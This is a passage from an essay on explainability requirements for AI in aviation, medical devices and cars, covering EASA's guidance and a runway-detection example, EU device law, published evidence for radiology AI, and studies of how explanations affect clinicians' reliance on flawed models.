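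In the second paper, Issue 02 of March 2024, EASA says that an applicant should assess its system against all seven of the expert group's requirements, using a version of ALTAI that the agency adapted for aviation. Most of the transparency questions now refer to a technical objective, such as recording data or monitoring the system's inputs. EASA deleted the question about whether users know the system's benefits, because it has nothing to do with safety. It also changed another question so that applicants have to assess users' understanding instead of surveying users about it. This is an improvement, since a pilot may sincerely report that she understands a display she has misread.

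EASA also narrowed the audience for explanations. The guidelines call for explanations to everyone a decision affects, directly or indirectly. The agency considers the general public protected by the safety rules as a whole and does not ask applicants to identify who else their system might affect. Explanations therefore go only to professionals, not to passengers.

EASA divides these professionals into two groups. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators need detailed information about the model's inner workings to find its limits and the causes of its errors. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance staff need information they can use while working. EASA uses the term "development and post-ops" explainability for the first group and "operational" explainability for the second. Its definition of explainability covers both and requires information to be understandable,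 reliable and provided at the right time.

How much the second group needs depends on how the system and the human share the work:

| Level | What the system does | EASA's example | Explanation during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Better display of nearby aircraft | None beyond existing design rules |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Proposing a diversion route | Enough to judge the proposal |
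| 2A | Carries out agreed tasks under full human oversight | Configuring the aircraft for landing | Feedback on what it decides and does |
| 2B | Shares tasks flexibly with a human | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to discuss and adjust a plan |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a human able to override it | One person managing several drones | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Decides and acts alone | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

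Operational explanations are not needed at the top level because nobody is there to use them, even though a mistake may be most dangerous at that level. Engineers and investigators still need their own explanations at every level.

### Assuring a trained model

Aircraft engineers use a V-model much like the one for cars, and it fails for trained networks in the same way. EASA addresses this with a W-shaped process it calls learning assurance. Engineers first specify the data quality they need and the conditions in which the model has to work, including the brightness and contrast of the camera image. They collect and label the data and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. After training and testing the model, they convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware, check that the conversion has not changed its behaviour, and test the converted version. Finally,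 they check whether the data and the specified conditions were appropriate.

Applicants should also provide generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data. A simple bound of this kind states that, with 95 per cent confidence, the true error rate is at most

observed error rate + √(ln 20 / 2n),

where n is the number of independent test cases. With 10,000 cases, the added margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take about 150 million cases. Sharper formulas need fewer, particularly if the model makes hardly any errors, but all of them assume that the test cases resemble what the aircraft will meet.

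EASA concedes that some of the methods for meeting its objectives do not exist yet for the most critical uses. Aviation engineers grade software by how bad a failure could be, with A for catastrophic and B for hazardous. For now, EASA will therefore not accept models trained on labelled data at grade A or B, and will accept models trained on unlabelled data only at the less severe grade D.

The expert group left open whether records and audits can replace an explanation no matter how severe the consequences. EASA has in effect adopted the strict reading for now, although it cites a lack of experience and proven methods, not a lack of explanations. Below the limit, it accepts that engineers may be unable to open the black box fully. If a risk remains, the applicant may have to add another layer of protection. Such a layer is a better substitute for an explanation than good records, because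 it can prevent an accident.

### A camera that finds the runway

One of the agency's worked examples is a landing aid by the company Daedalean. EASA and Daedalean report that they had already studied the assurance of neural networks in two joint projects. The aid is for small aircraft landing on hard runways by day and in good visibility. A camera on the nose takes pictures, and a neural network locates the four corners of the runway. Ordinary software then calculates the aircraft's position and how far it has strayed from the correct approach path. The system only displays this guidance, so EASA puts it at level 1A.

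People marked the corners by hand in the training pictures. A separate group prepared the test pictures, which included runways absent from the training data, and nobody labelled them until testing began. Engineers used saliency maps to check whether the network was relying on the runway or on something beside it. These maps can mislead, but here they were only one of several checks, and the people using them knew their weaknesses.

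What the pilot has to be told depends on the stage of the flight:

- Before take-off, she needs to know from training and instructions where the system works, and what to do if it reports that it is uncertain or outside those conditions. EASA calls this knowledge "latent explainability", because the pilot can later use it to work out for herself why the system behaves as it does.
- During the approach, the display shows her the deviation from the correct path, a measure of uncertainty, and an enlarged picture of the runway with the corners the network has found.
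- If the camera image is too unlike the training data, or the uncertainty too high, the system switches off its guidance. She needs to learn this in time to land by eye or abort the landing.
- After the flight, she needs nothing, but investigators need the recorded inputs and outputs.

The picture with the corners is an unusually good explanation. The system calculates the position from the corners, so the guidance will be accurate if they are in the right place, and the pilot can check them against the runway in front of her. She does not have to understand the network or trust a written explanation of it. However, she may miss a corner that is only slightly off, and the method depends on an intermediate result that a person can recognise, which a purely end-to-end system would not have.

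The example is a demonstration and does not certify the software. EASA assumes that a failure could contribute to a hazardous situation. This would normally put the software at grade B, which the agency does not currently accept.

Under EASA's general rules on timing, a system should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, which changes how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, EASA sees "no need or benefit" in explaining the action as it happens, and the explanation can come afterwards. The agency also rejects systems that encourage people to rely on them too much, and wants tests to verify that users can still supervise the system, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not include.

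Recording for accident investigators should start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. On an aircraft, the memory holding the recording must survive a crash, and the applicant must supply the tools to find and read it. A similar rule could have helped the family in the *Benavides* case.

### From concept paper to rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). According to EASA, the proposed specifications respond to the AI Act's high-risk requirements and to Article 108, the aviation counterpart of the two articles on vehicles. They cover transparency and human oversight, among other subjects, and do not depend on a particular technology (Halldale, *Navigating the Runway*). A second proposal was due in 2026 to build this general framework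 into the rules for each field of aviation (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September the agency was moving towards these field-specific requirements.

EASA (2026) opened a draft of Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to level 3, where the human may be far away or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Aviation is therefore further along than road transport in translating the AI Act's requirements into guidance.

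### What makers of medical AI must disclose

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients is usually a medical device under Regulation 2017/745, or Regulation 2017/746 if it analyses samples such as blood. The manufacturer must supply instructions covering the device's purpose, performance and remaining risks, and needs clinical evidence that it works. For all but the least risky devices, a private certification company called a notified body checks the evidence. Most of this evidence stays confidential. Regulation 2017/745 requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class, and most AI software for reading scans is in a lower class.

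The AI Act will add its own duties, and manufacturers wanted to know how these fit with their duties under the medical device rules. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced official answers on 19 June 2025. National device regulators in the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG) adopted the answers jointly with the board of national AI authorities. The answers are not legally binding and do not represent the Commission's position, according to the introduction to MDCG's *Interplay between the Medical Devices Regulation*.

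OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices that need a notified body are also high-risk under the AI Act, but that this does not move them into a higher class under device law. A manufacturer may therefore have to write the instructions Article 13 requires without having to publish a summary of its clinical evidence. It can keep one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws, as long as they cover everything each law requires.

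The guidance also covers explainability and the difference between a "deployer" in the AI Act and a "user" in device law, according to GMP Publishing's *Dual application of MDR/IVDR and AI Act for AI-based medical devices*. The difference affects what information people receive. A hospital is a deployer, and its doctors are users. A woman who checks a mole with an app at home is a user but not a deployer, because she is not acting professionally. She should get the instructions that device law requires, but Article 13 of the AI Act is written for deployers.

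Patients gain little from the right to an explanation in Article 86, because it covers uses such as emergency triage but not medical devices in general. If software misses a tumour on a scan, the patient cannot use this right to learn what part the software played.

### How much evidence is public

Since the law leaves most publication to manufacturers, researchers have counted what they can find. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on all 173 AI products for radiology that an independent register listed as certified for sale in Europe in 2023. They compared the results with a similar review of 100 products in 2020:

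| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products with at least one peer-reviewed paper | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence of an effect on decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

The first two rows show progress, but a third of the products still had no published paper. Most of the papers measured accuracy, and an accurate product does not help patients if doctors ignore it or already find everything it finds. The notified body may have seen unpublished evidence for the products without papers, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot see it.

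*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined fewer products in more depth. It scored the public documentation of 14 certified radiology products against its own questionnaire. The scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1. The documentation had the least information on the training data, ethical matters such as consent, and the limits of use. The scores depend on the questionnaire, but the gaps matter under any scoring system. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients needs to know whether the training data included elderly patients, and the manufacturer could disclose this without having to explain any of the product's outputs.

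### The case for validation instead of explanation

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks medicine should not require explanations of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors have long relied on treatments nobody could explain, such as aspirin, which they prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Well-explained treatments have often turned out to be useless or harmful because the theory behind them was wrong. He argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying that a method works matters more than explaining how. He therefore thinks regulators should demand careful testing for a specific use and discourage any other use.

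Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They accept that a good explanation would be useful but doubt that present methods supply one. A heat map may mark part of a lung on an X-ray without showing whether the network reacted to signs of pneumonia, to the edge of the heart or to some texture no doctor would notice. The doctor then assumes it reacted to whatever seems medically sensible, and is reassured. Ghassemi and her colleagues accept such methods as tools for developers and auditors, who look at many cases, but not as a justification for a decision about one patient. For that, they would rely on thorough validation, including tests at other hospitals.

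One reply is that validation can fail when the data are misleading. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One model learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals had treated asthma patients so intensively that fewer of them died. Testing the model on more of these records would have confirmed the rule, but a hospital that followed it would have sent home some of the patients in greatest danger. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the model's rules. They then rejected a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same rule without their noticing.

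This is a strong objection to validation on old records. It is weaker against London's position, since a trial in which the model guided treatment could have exposed the error, though it might also have led to deaths. The objection also supports Rudin's preference for models that people can read, but not the use of heat maps.

A second reply is that an aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, while a model has to work with different patients, scanners and record-keeping habits. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used American model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the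 recommended alarm level, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

The developer's validation had not been enough, but outsiders showed this by validating the model again on local patients, without anyone having to explain how it worked. On balance, the case supports London and Ghassemi, provided that hospitals keep testing the product after they buy it.

Neither reply solves the problem of the individual patient. If a validated model is right nine times out of ten, the doctor still needs to know whether it is wrong about this patient. Explanations would be worth requiring if they helped her find out, and researchers can test whether they do.

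### Do explanations help doctors catch errors?

The most direct test is Jabbour and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The researchers gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, including X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some cases came with the output of an ordinary model, and others with the output of a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to find pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models marked areas with no bearing on the diagnosis.

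| Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI | No explanation | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have revealed that the models were biased, but showing them recovered only about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The clinicians were answering an online survey, and might have been more careful with real patients, or less careful at the end of a long shift.

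The type of explanation also matters. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. When the advice was right, physicians who saw the important area marked on the image were correct 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those who saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6 and 26.1 per cent. Marking the image made physicians more inclined to accept good advice but did not protect them from bad advice. Because every physician received an explanation, the experiment did not test how they would have done without one.

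Results from 2025 are mixed. Chanda and colleagues asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images, with an ordinary AI system and with one that explained its reasons in dermatologists' own terms. The explanations raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, which suggests that explanations work better when they name features doctors already look for. However, this figure is an average over all the images and does not measure how many of the system's errors the dermatologists caught.

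*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how errors in a chatbot's written advice affect physicians. The 44 participants, all physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, received six cases with recommendations from a chatbot. For half of them, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate mistakes. That group scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent for the other group. The study did not compare advice with and without reasons, but it shows that a short course does not reliably protect against fluent text that is wrong.

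These experiments support Ghassemi and her colleagues on heat maps for individual patients, but they leave open whether other kinds of explanation could help. The landing aid's picture of the runway differs from a heat map because the pilot can check it against what she sees herself. None of the four studies tested that kind of explanation on a system's errors.

### When the system acts first

EASA's rule for time-critical situations fits the car's emergency brake well, so the guidelines' requirement for a timely explanation must mean an explanation given before or after the car brakes.

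Explaining a system before it is used is harder on the road than in the air. Pilots have to train, while drivers may never open the manual, so a carmaker can rely much less on latent explainability. However, it can design the system to switch itself off, as the landing aid does, and to light a dashboard lamp as soon as the camera is dirty or the street too dark. The driver then knows, perhaps minutes ahead, that she has to drive without the system. This would not have saved the pedestrian with the umbrella unless the software had flagged the image as unfamiliar. Switching off also suits only systems a person can do without. A driverless shuttle has to stop safely when its confidence level drops too low, since nobody on board can take over.

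For review after an event, continuous recording carries over to cars better than the volume of camera data suggests. If a car tracks 20 objects, scores each ten times a second and stores every score in four bytes, it records 800 bytes a second, or about 2.9 megabytes an hour. Adding times and positions would multiply this several times, but the data would still fit easily on a cheap memory card. The score of 0.4 would then be available after a near miss as well as after a collision.

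London's argument is stronger for the brake than for a diagnosis, because validation is the only protection that works in the second available. But the brake is harder to validate. The Michigan researchers had more than 2,000 cases of sepsis from a single hospital system in under a year, whereas a carmaker would need millions of hours of driving to record enough deaths. Road tests therefore have to concentrate on situations that someone suspects are dangerous, and explanations for engineers can help find them.

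The clinicians in these experiments followed the biased model even though they had the X-ray in front of them and time to think. Drivers who supervise a car are in a worse position, so a regulator should not count on-screen explanations as a safeguard until drivers have performed better with them than without them in simulated failures.
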